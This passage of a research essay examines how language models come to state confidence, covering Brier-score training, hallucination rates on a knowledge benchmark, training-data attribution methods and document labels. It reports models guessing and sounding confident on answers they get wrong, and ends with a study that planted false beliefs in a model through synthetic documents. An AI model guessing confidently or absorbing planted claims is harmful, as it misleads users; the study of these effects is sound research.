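The result is still useful as a measure of what post-training changes. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their chat versions. Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. It rose by 54 points in a Gemma pair and fell by 3 in a Mistral pair. Each pair shares the same pretraining, so pretraining text can't explain the shifts. Some of the shifts may come from the base models' difficulty with the format. The two larger Llama base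 models gave a usable answer only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model did so only 11% of the time.

Cho and Koshiyama also tested seventeen models in six languages, and the variance in skew between models was 4.7 times the variance between languages. If models mainly copied the conventions of each language, language should account for more of the variance. However, models differ in pretraining text as well as post-training, and the conventions for stating a probability may vary less between languages than those for hedging in words.

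### Rewards that favour honest probabilities

If post-training can make models overconfident, training with a different reward should be able to reduce that overconfidence. The Brier score is suitable because it is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions of similar difficulty and gets 60 right. It could attach "90%" to every answer, or "60%".

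| Stated confidence | Penalty per right answer | Penalty per wrong answer | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81 = 33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24 |

If the model has to attach the same number to every answer, the lowest total it can get is 24. A grader that checked only the answers would give the model 60 points whichever number it attached, and a reward model with the usual bias would score "90%" higher.

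Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted this rule to a language model, which assigns a probability to every number it might write after "Confidence:". They averaged the Brier penalty over those numbers:

loss = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability that the model writes "i%", and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model in the example wrote "90%" four times in five and "60%" otherwise, its average loss would be 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.312. Always writing "60%" would lower it to 0.24. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the number closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs a record of which answers were right, but nobody has to decide how sure the model should have been.

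Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on one set of questions and tested on new questions from that set and on four other sets. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.28 to 0.11 in Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 in Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 in Qwen. Llama improved most on the set used for training, from 0.48 to 0.04, and hardly at all on one of the others, from 0.147 to 0.139. Before this training, asking Llama three times and averaging its stated confidence left its average ECE at 0.28.

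The training used only percentages, but the models also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones when they rated their confidence as high, medium or low, so they had learned more than to lower their percentages. This is good evidence that post-training can change how a model expresses confidence without any change to its pretraining text.

### How often current models guess

The choice of reward also determines whether guessing raises a model's expected score. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. The best policy under this rule is always to guess.

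Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, uses a different rule for the main score on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. As Artificial Analysis (2025) explained when it introduced the test, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining to answer scores 0. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only if *p* is above 50%.

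Artificial Analysis separately reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals combined. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

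How often a model guesses seems to be largely separate from how much it knows. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the test, yet Artificial Analysis (2025) found that it guessed on 88% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate fell by 38 percentage points in the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. At OpenAI, the rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) noted happened without a loss of accuracy.

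The way people hedge on the web can't have changed much between two versions of a model, but a developer can start rewarding "I don't know" at any time and has a commercial reason to do so. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives fewer hallucinations as one of the main reasons for that model's high overall score. Post-training is therefore a likely cause of these changes, but the figures don't prove it, because Artificial Analysis tests finished models, and two versions may also differ in size, pretraining text or how long they reason before answering. Comparing Google's models with OpenAI's is even less informative, because nearly everything about them could differ.

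The hallucination rate also doesn't measure calibration. A model that declined every question would score 0%, however many answers it knew. And the rate doesn't show how confident the wrong answers sounded, so a model that said it was guessing would score the same as one that stated the same guesses as fact.

### Written norms and the people who write them

Some developers publish rules for how their models should express doubt. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, says that Claude should acknowledge its uncertainty where relevant and avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". Wording that follows this rule is faithful to the model's own confidence, in Yona and colleagues' sense. The constitution also says that Claude's uncertainty should be calibrated and based on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts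 with the positions of official scientific or government bodies.

The constitution treats some hedging as dishonest, using the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people. Scientists often hedge to protect their reputations or show deference to colleagues, and a model that followed the constitution could not be vague for those reasons alone. Its honesty rules apply only to sincere claims, so Claude may still write a one-sided persuasive essay if a user asks. The passage on honesty contains no instruction to use percentages or epistemic-status labels.

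A written rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. Claude Opus 5.5 was released months after the constitution and still guessed on half of the questions it could not answer correctly.

Community norms might reach a model through the people who write its training guidelines or the rules for grading its answers. Someone who learned on a rationalist forum to state how sure they are, and why, might put that habit into a guideline. A few such authors could influence the model more than thousands of forum posts, because training could apply their guideline to a large share of its answers, however little of the forum's text was in the pretraining data.

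This second route is an inference with little direct evidence. The constitution uses words that are common on rationalist forums, such as "calibrated" and "epistemic", but statisticians and philosophers used them first. Its passage on honesty doesn't cite any forum as a source. Li and colleagues used a scoring rule that is popular with forecasters, but they say they were inspired by its use in training older machine-learning classifiers. Drafts of guidelines or interviews with their authors would be better evidence than shared vocabulary.

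### What post-training has to work with

Defenders of the other two views can reply that post-training works on habits the model already has. In the formula for RLHF, the reward multiplies each response's original probability, so a phrase with a probability of zero stays at zero however large its reward. A rare phrase will seldom appear during training, so the reward has few chances to reinforce it.

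*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* works this out for stated percentages. In reinforcement learning, the average push towards a given confidence value is

push = π × (u − ū)

where π is the probability that the model states the value, u is the average reward for stating it, and ū is the average reward over all the values the model might state. Suppose a model's answers are right half the time, but it states "95%" on 999 answers in 1,000 and "50%" on the other one. With the Brier score as a penalty, the push towards "50%" is about 0.0002. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 250 times as large.

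Wang and colleagues found that three open reasoning models used a narrow range of confidence values. They sampled ten answers per question, and fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 50%. Confidence was mostly high even for wrong answers. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward equal to the answer's correctness minus its Brier penalty. ECE fell, but the model mostly moved between a few high values and became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

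This shows that a confidence habit can survive a reward that penalises it, but not that the habit came from pretraining. All three models had already been through post-training, which might have given them their preference for high numbers. More post-training helped to remove it. The researchers took the model's own answers, replaced the stated confidence with targets spread evenly from low to high, and fine-tuned the model on the result. When they then applied reinforcement learning, calibration and discrimination improved for all five methods they tried.

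Fine-tuning can therefore supply habits that the model lacks, which weakens the reply. Pretraining may still make some habits easier to bring out than others. A base model that had seen many explicit probabilities, attached to claims of very different strength, might state a wider range of numbers before any later training, which would then have more to select from. Rationalist forums and forecasting sites contain that kind of text, but this effect is a conjecture.

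## Tracing stated confidence to training documents

If forum posts full of explicit probabilities widen the range of numbers a model states, as conjectured earlier, we should be able to trace some of those numbers back to the posts. Data attribution methods are designed to do this. They estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output, such as "90%".

### From retraining to gradients

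The ideal method is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the two models. Their loss on an output, which is low when a model finds the output probable, shows what the document did:

influence of document = loss on output without the document − loss on output with it

A positive result means the document made the output more probable.

Nobody can measure every document's effect by retraining the model without it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public pretraining corpus has 3.1 billion documents, which would mean 3.1 billion further training runs. The results would also be noisy, because retraining a model with a different random seed can change it more than removing one document does.

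Most practical methods use gradients instead. A model's gradient on a text shows, for each of its internal numbers, how quickly the loss on that text would rise if the number increased. A training step on a document *d* moves the numbers a small distance η against the document's gradient, g_d. If g_q is the gradient on the output, the loss on the output changes by about

change in loss ≈ −η × (g_d · g_q)

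The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, with g_q = (4, 3) and η = 0.01. If a document's gradient is (3, 4), its dot product with g_q is 24, so a training step on that document lowers the loss by about 0.24. If the gradient is (−4, 3), the dot product is −7, and the step raises the loss by about 0.07.

Influence functions, the best-known attribution methods, add a correction for the curvature of the training loss, which gives less weight to changes that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Computing the exact correction takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers approximate it or leave it out. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Under the Influence* that the theory assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural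 networks.

### How TracVC works

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) applied this idea to stated confidence in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. Their method, TracVC, seems to be the only published one for this. It compares the influence of documents about the question with the influence of documents about confidence.

The procedure starts with two prompts. The first gives the model a question, such as "Who was the person who escaped from Alcatraz?", and tells it to reply with only the answer. The second asks for the probability that the answer is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. The resulting text contains the question, the answer, the request for a probability and the stated number.

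Two keyword searches then retrieve ten training documents each. The first uses the words of the question and answer to find what Xia and colleagues call content-related documents. The second uses the words of the request and the stated number to find confidence-related documents. Both rank documents with BM25, a standard formula that favours documents containing the query's words, especially rare ones. The researchers search the pretraining and post-training data separately.

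The researchers scored each document by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the gradient of the four-part text. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so a document doesn't score higher just because its gradient is unusually large. They calculated gradients only for the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

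Finally, they compared every content-related document with every confidence-related one, which gives 100 pairs per question when each set has ten documents. The content-over-confidence ratio is the number of pairs in which the content-related document scored higher, divided by the number in which it scored lower. Ignoring ties, a ratio of *r* means the content-related document scored higher in r / (1 + r) of the pairs, so a ratio of 0.78 corresponds to 44% of pairs.

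Xia and colleagues used 4,817 questions from five collections to test eleven versions of four models, including three from the OLMo family. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo, publishes the family's training data. The table shows the share of pairs that content-related documents won in the finished OLMo models. Each model's name ends with its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Ratio | Pretraining documents | Post-training documents | Both | Both, without the stated number |
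|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 43% | 44% | 44% | 43% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 53% | 63% | 59% | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 53% | 55% | 54% | 54% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty without basing them on the subject of the question, and that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The results look less dramatic as shares, because content-related documents won more than 40% of pairs even in OLMo2-13B.

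### Size, correctness and post-training

OLMo2-13B had the lowest share of the three, and Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns of style. But it was the only 13-billion-parameter model they tested, and showing a trend with size would require testing several sizes from one family.

In OLMo2-13B, content-related documents did better on questions that the model answered correctly. The correlation was strong and statistically significant, but the smaller OLMo models did not show it. The researchers suggest that a model answers correctly when it has seen similar examples in training, and then relies on them more for its confidence. The keyword search could also produce this result, because a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to appear in the same documents as the words of its question, so the search finds better matches for it.

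Post-training with direct preference optimization or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increased the ratio in OLMo-7B and in a Llama model, but not in the two OLMo 2 models. Post-training generally didn't move a model's ratio across 1. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining may determine which side of 1 a model falls on, which would count against the later-training view.

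The comparison is too narrow to support that conclusion. The earliest version of each model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which could explain the result equally well. All the documents in the comparison also came from post-training data. Testing the base models would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whether the scores explain the stated number

The last column of the table shows the most serious problem for TracVC. When the researchers removed the stated number from the four-part text, the results hardly changed. They interpret this as evidence that the method is robust, but a method meant to explain why a model stated 90% should give different results when the 90% is removed.

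The stated number is only a few tokens long, whereas the request for it has 21 words, so the gradient may mostly reflect the question, the answer and the request. Using input embeddings makes this more likely. A token's embedding can't affect the loss on a text that doesn't contain the token, so its gradient there is zero. Only tokens that a document shares with the four-part text can therefore contribute to the dot product. These gradients also carry information from the model's higher layers, as Xia and colleagues note, and that information determines how much each shared token counts. Even so, a document containing "probability" and "correct" has an advantage because the request contains the same words.

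This doesn't explain the difference between OLMo2-13B and OLMo2-7B. Both received the same prompts, so the difference must come from the models themselves, but it could come from how they process requests for a probability rather than how they choose one.

A fairer test would score each document twice, once with the text ending in "0.9" and once with it ending in "0.5", and take the difference:

contrast = score for "0.9" − score for "0.5"

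The question, answer and request are the same both times, so most of their effect would cancel. Sindlinger and colleagues used this kind of contrast to trace grammatical knowledge, comparing a correct sentence with a nearly identical incorrect one. For two of their four grammatical patterns, the correct sentence alone did not identify the relevant training data.

The result for OLMo2-13B also depends on how one summarises the scores. For more than half of the questions, the highest-scoring document was a confidence-related one from pretraining, but the ten content-related documents had a higher average score than the ten confidence-related ones. Xia and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and adopt the ratio as a more balanced measure.

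Suppose, for example, that all ten content-related documents score 0.09, while six confidence-related documents score 0.10 and four score 0.02. A confidence-related document ranks first, and confidence-related documents score higher in 60 of the 100 pairs, for a ratio of 0.67. But they average only 0.068, compared with 0.09 for the content-related documents. The ratio counts a difference of 0.01 the same as a difference of 0.07, so it can't show which set had more influence in total.

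### What the keyword search finds

TracVC counts documents as confidence-related if they share words with the request for confidence. These might include a statistics exercise or a survey form. A forum answer such as "I think it's Frank Morris, but I'd check" expresses doubt about the question the model was asked, but it shares almost no words with the request. The search would probably miss it, or count it as content-related because of the name. Xia and colleagues recognise that one document can carry information about both content and confidence, and that keyword matching misses relevant documents with different wording.

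TracVC's results provide little evidence about hedging conventions, because most epistemic-status labels would not rank highly in either search and the study did not sort documents by website or community.

The results also don't distinguish the copying view from the own-estimate view. Even a model with an excellent internal estimate would have to learn what a probability between 0 and 1 is and how people write one. It would learn that from documents about probability, which could outscore documents about Alcatraz even if the model's stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. To show that a low ratio is harmful, researchers would have to find that models with lower ratios are worse calibrated. Xia and colleagues compared the ratio with accuracy but not with calibration.

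They may also have searched the wrong pretraining data. They used an existing index of Dolma v1.7, which they list as the pretraining corpus for both OLMo 2 models. But Liu and colleagues, who built the OLMoTrace search tool, list a different corpus, olmo-mix-1124, for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The smaller models probably used it too, since their full names also contain "1124". The two corpora may overlap, but some of the documents the search found may not have been in OLMo 2's training data. The scores would not show this, because a researcher can calculate a gradient for any text, whether or not the model was trained on it.

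The mismatch affects only the pretraining results. The post-training data appears to match the models, and in that data confidence-related documents again influenced OLMo2-13B's stated confidence more often than content-related ones, which had more influence in 44% of pairs.

### How far to trust attribution scores

Several papers from late 2026 tested attribution methods in settings where the researchers knew which documents mattered. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on a full corpus, then again without sentences that had a particular property, such as containing words like "anymore" that normally need a negative. The largest model trained on the full corpus preferred correct sentences like "I'm not playing anymore" to incorrect ones like "I'm playing anymore" 86% of the time. When trained without the "anymore"-type sentences, it did so 54% of the time, close to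 the 50% expected from guessing. The full-corpus model had evidently learned the rule from the sentences that were later removed, so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

On average, the methods gave such sentences higher scores than others, but their success varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences had the right property. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts about the world. Some high-ranking sentences without the right property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Plain gradient similarity, the family TracVC belongs to, was consistently the weakest of the three methods.

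Sindlinger and colleagues also found that dividing by the length of the gradient, as TracVC does, gives a lot of weight to very short texts. When they traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the highest-ranked sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

Repetition also makes attribution less reliable, which matters here because conventions are repeated by many people. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so it could have learned them only from the fine-tuning documents. They measured how many of the documents behind each fact appeared at the top of the ranking. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, one leading method's success rate fell from about 90% to below 10%, and another's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents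 that imitated the question's format reduced the first method's success rate to almost zero. TracVC's confidence-related documents may have a similar advantage, since the search selects them for resembling the prompt.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging. The evidence for a fact sits in a few tokens, and a score for the whole document mixes these with many irrelevant ones. The usual loss makes this worse. If a model gives a token probability *p*, then

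gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(p / (1 − p)). For a token with a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the token almost disappears from the score. When the researchers used the log-odds and kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, the success rate of a simple gradient method rose from 1% to 100% in one test.

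The same effect probably applies to familiar hedges. A model trained on many posts that begin "Epistemic status:" will predict "status" after "Epistemic" with near certainty. That token would then produce almost no gradient in the posts from which the model learned the phrase, so a standard score would understate their influence.

Schoenegger and Roth, who co-authored the TracVC paper, have since published evidence against one of the method's steps. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), they compared twelve attribution methods on 35 fine-tuned models, testing how well one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Between keyword methods and gradient methods it was no more than 65%, where chance is 50%. They advise researchers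 who use a method that needs little compute to narrow down the documents for one that needs more to choose two of the same type. TracVC uses keywords to choose twenty documents from each corpus and gradients to score them, so it may never score the most influential documents.

Keyword search is especially poor at tracing style. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on old books. They made two copies of each model, then trained one copy to make a generated text more likely and the other to make it less likely. They ranked training passages as more influential the more their loss differed between the copies. To check the ranking, they trained the original model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability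 of the generated text changed.

On Wikipedia, the top passage from a keyword search changed the probability by 159%, more than any other method's top passage. On the books, twenty passages changed it by 471% when chosen by the new method, 104% when chosen by keyword search, and 43% when chosen at random. A single passage chosen by the new method changed it by 98%, which suggests that many passages each contribute a little to a model's style. The measure ignores whether the probability rose or fell, but the new method's passages also had the largest effect when the researchers removed passages from the books and retrained the model. That test covered only four generated sentences.

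Hedging is closer to style than to fact, so searching for the few documents behind a model's "I think" may be misguided. None of these studies tested stated confidence, and most of the models were small or had only been fine-tuned. But they suggest that TracVC combines the weakest kind of gradient score with a search method poorly suited to style. *OLMoTrace* uses a much simpler search for exact matches and warns explicitly that a match doesn't show that a document caused an output.

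### What it would take to trace a community

No published study appears to have traced stated confidence to a community or website. The natural approach would be to score every document and add up the scores by source:

influence of site = sum of the influence of its documents

Researchers can group documents by site for open models, since *OLMoTrace* can show the original web address for most pretraining documents. But adding up the small effects of individual documents can give a very different result from removing the whole group.

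Suppose each of a forum's 5,000 posts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of teaching a model some habit. With all of them in the training data, the model has a 99.3% chance of learning it. Removing one post lowers that chance by only about 0.0007 percentage points, because the other posts can teach the same habit. Adding up this effect for all 5,000 posts gives 3.4 percentage points, but removing the whole forum would lower the chance by 99.3 points.

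Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found the same sort of underestimate in real data. They removed groups of 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, retrained, and compared the results with the summed scores. The sums were often far too small, but their ranking of the groups closely matched the ranking from retraining, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The models were simple classifiers, and the researchers show that the rankings need not match in general. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for how far the examples in a group push the model in similar directions. The resulting scores matched retraining better in six tests, none of which used a language model.

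Koh and colleagues also calculated the influence of each person who had written training examples for a language task, and found that it was unrelated to how many examples the person had written. If the same is true of websites, a forum's small share of the training text would be a poor guide to its influence.

Even an accurate sum of a site's attribution scores would not show why the site matters. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn that a text's structure, source and vocabulary can all produce the same score. LessWrong might score highly because its members write about probability, regardless of how they hedge. To identify the cause, researchers would have to change the training data and retrain the model.

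High scores don't guarantee that such a change will work. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), a study of influential fine-tuning examples, notes that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data. Matlin and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers tried to make a small model less toxic by removing the documents that most influenced its toxic output. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but clearly damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Penalising particular tokens worked far better.

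A study of a forum's influence would need several versions of the same model.

| Training data | What a comparison with the full corpus would show |
|---|---|
| Full corpus, with different random seeds | How much models vary by chance |
| Without the forum | The forum's total effect |
| Without an equal amount of text on similar subjects | The effect of losing that much relevant text |
| With the forum's labels, probabilities and hedges edited out | The effect of its conventions, apart from its subjects |
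| With the forum repeated ten times | Whether a larger share would have a visible effect |

Each version would need the same total amount of training text. The researchers would measure answer frequencies, stated numbers and verbal markers separately, since these can change independently. They would need to test both plain questions and prompts that resemble forum posts, because the copying view predicts a much larger effect on the forum-style prompts. Finally, they would need to give every version the same post-training and test it again. If the differences between versions disappeared, that would support the later-training view.

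A small version of the experiment would take little compute. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor. But their Wikipedia model had learned only about a fifth of the facts that its training text covered well, and a model that weak is unlikely to state meaningful percentages. A study of this size could still measure which markers a model uses and how it spreads probability over possible answers.

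The forum may also be too small for its removal to have a detectable effect. If it supplied 0.02% of a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens, the largest that Sindlinger and colleagues used, removing it would take out about 1.1 million tokens. The effect could easily be smaller than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Repeating the forum's text would make an effect easier to detect, but it would measure the forum's influence at a larger share of the corpus than it actually has. Researchers could use summed influence scores to pick the few communities most likely to matter and retrain only for those.

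## What labels on a document change in what a model learns

The evidence so far mostly concerns how models express confidence. A label at the top of a post might also affect which claims a model treats as true when it answers related questions. For example, a model trained on a post that begins "Epistemic status: speculative" might rely less on the post's claims than if the author had left the label out.

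The pretraining loss counts every word of a claim in full, whatever comes before it. But the model directly learns how likely the claim is after the label "speculative", and this does not necessarily carry over to text without the label.

A toy model shows how much might carry over. Suppose a speculative post claims that monks dug a certain lake, and the model starts out undecided. Let *s* be what the model learns about the claim in general, and *l* what it learns about the claim in posts with this label:

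log-odds of the claim after the label = s + l

log-odds of the claim without the label = s

Both *s* and *l* start at zero, and each training step raises them equally because either one improves the prediction by the same amount. When the model gives the claim a probability of 90% after the label, it gives it 75% without the label, so the label has weakened the claim only slightly. With more training, the figures reach 99% and 91%, and the label has lost most of its effect. The label would matter much more if unlabelled documents denied the claim, because they would push *s* down and *l* would have to make up the difference.

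Real models have billions of parameters and need not split the learning equally, so these figures are only illustrative.

### Random tags that marked reliable text

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) provided the first good evidence that labels can affect learning. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two kinds of text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Questions used only the alias, for example asking what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

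Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. In the first phase of training, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did. The second phase used new aliases and contained only definitions, so the tags were the only evidence of which definitions were reliable.

After the second phase, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict the words about equally well, but it used the definitions with the reliable tag more when answering questions.

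Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. Gradient alignment may be part of the explanation. After the first phase, the gradient on a new definition was better aligned with the gradients on questions about it if the definition had the reliable tag, so a training step on that definition would do more to improve the answers. The researchers are not sure what causes the alignment.

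The model ignored the tags when they were uninformative, with each right only half the time. When they were right 95% of the time, it relied on them too much, and absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. If a forum's labels worked the same way, a model might discount a sound argument because its author had modestly called it speculative.

On the direct questions about names, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable tag, which is hard to explain. Perhaps the first phase mainly taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, but the new tag did not do better when the researchers merged the two phases into one.

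An epistemic-status label would need a similar track record to have this effect. Other training text could supply one, but many speculative posts address questions that no other document settles, so training could not reward the model for treating their claims as less reliable. The experiment also used each tag on hundreds of definitions, far more often than most free-text labels recur.

A label's meaning may not be enough to replace that record. In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first phase and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better when asked for the name, but not when asked about details such as where the person had lived. All these experiments used toy data, and the effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

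### Web addresses before documents

Pretraining experiments have tested a different kind of label, the address of the website a document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put an address such as "en.wikipedia.org" before each document. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model learned to use the address but not to predict it. They removed the addresses for the last 10% of training to prepare the model for prompts without one.

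The models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens. They were tested on ten sets of questions, with no address in the prompt.

| Text before each training document | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| None, with 240 billion tokens | 56.7% |
| Address, removed for the last 10% of training | 56.7% |
| A random string for each address, removed for the last 10% | 56.7% |
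| A short description of the topic, removed for the last 10% | 56.6% |
| Address throughout | 50.3% |

Addresses gave the same improvement as 50% more training data. Random strings worked equally well, so the labels only had to mark which documents belonged together, and the meaning of a word like "wikipedia" wasn't necessary. The improvement was one percentage point, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, though they expect little variation between runs.

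The last row is the most relevant to epistemic labels. A model that had always seen an address in training scored 5.4 points worse than the standard model when the prompt had none. Some of what it had learned seems to have depended on the address, as in the toy model, though the unfamiliar format may also have lowered its score. A final phase of training on plain text more than made up the difference. Very few web pages have an epistemic-status label, so a normal corpus contains plenty of unlabeled text to offset a similar loss.

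Adding an address to the prompt can also steer a finished model. On a test of common sense, the model trained with addresses scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses could steer it too. So the model had learned that accuracy varies by source. The address of a rationalist forum might also change a model's hedging, but the researchers measured only accuracy and toxicity.

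*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tested whether training is faster when documents are labelled with full web addresses, quality scores, or broad categories of topic and format. With addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. The other labels made no noticeable difference.

A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that those labels had been too coarse. It used the same quality scores, which rate how educational a page is, but did not round them to 3, 4 or 5. The model again needed only 60 billion tokens with the finer scores, and 80 billion with more specific descriptions of topic and format.

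This is discouraging for simple epistemic labels. Raemon's proposed menu for LessWrong had three options, as many as the quality score that didn't help. Free-text labels are much more specific, but a model can't use them to group documents if each one is unique. The comparison is loose because these studies measured how fast models learned, not whether they relied less on low-scoring pages.

### When labels make a model worse

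Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used an artificial language to show that labels can also do harm, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Five choices, each between two sets of rules, determined the grammar of each sentence, which gave 32 possible grammars. During training, half the sentences came with labels that revealed some or all of the choices. The researchers then gave the models the start of a sentence without labels and checked whether they completed it grammatically.

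| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with three labels | Trained with five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 88% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 86% | 82% |

To continue a prompt *x* without a label, a model has to consider every label *j* that the text might have had:

p(continuation | x) = Σⱼ p(continuation | x, j) × p(j | x)

Labels make the first factor easier to learn. But a model that receives the label is trained less on inferring *j*, which is the second factor. Only long prompts contain enough clues to make up for this.

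Most questions to chatbots are short. A question like "What is the capital of Australia?" gives few clues about what kind of document it might have come from, so a model that had learned different habits for different labels might have trouble choosing among those habits. Real corpora are far less extreme than this one, in which half the sentences had labels.

Higuchi and colleagues also found that the expected calibration error of the models' next-token probabilities fell during training, and that labels made no significant difference to it. Theirs is the only one of these pretraining studies to report calibration, and it covers neither stated confidence nor natural language.

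In all the experiments with labels placed before the text, the researchers left the labels out of the loss, whereas "Epistemic status: speculative" in a forum post is ordinary text that a model also learns to predict. Fan and colleagues came closer to this by putting the label after the document and including it in the loss. The three-level quality score then did help, perhaps because predicting it required the model to evaluate the text. Epistemic-status labels usually come first, before the model has any text to evaluate.

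### Documents marked as false

None of the pretraining studies tested whether a label makes a model doubt a particular claim, but fine-tuning experiments have, using labels much stronger than "speculative". *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model then used many of these claims in its reasoning and defended them in arguments.

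The researchers then opened every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the warning also listed the false parts. Both warnings weakened models' belief in blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but made little or no difference to their belief in more plausible ones. Yet the models easily spotted the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy.

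Slocum and colleagues also attributed the claims to well-known institutions, to invented ones or to no source, and found no clear difference. This seems to conflict with the results on random tags, but those tags had perfectly predicted which definitions were true. Here the model had not been trained on sources that predicted truth, and it saw the same claim in tens of thousands of documents. In the toy model, that much repetition would leave the label with almost no effect.

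The researchers put a meaningless marker before every document, left it out of the loss, and mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text. The model mentioned the false claim less often on loosely related questions, but believed it about as firmly as before. A label can therefore affect when a model talks about a claim without affecting whether the model accepts it.

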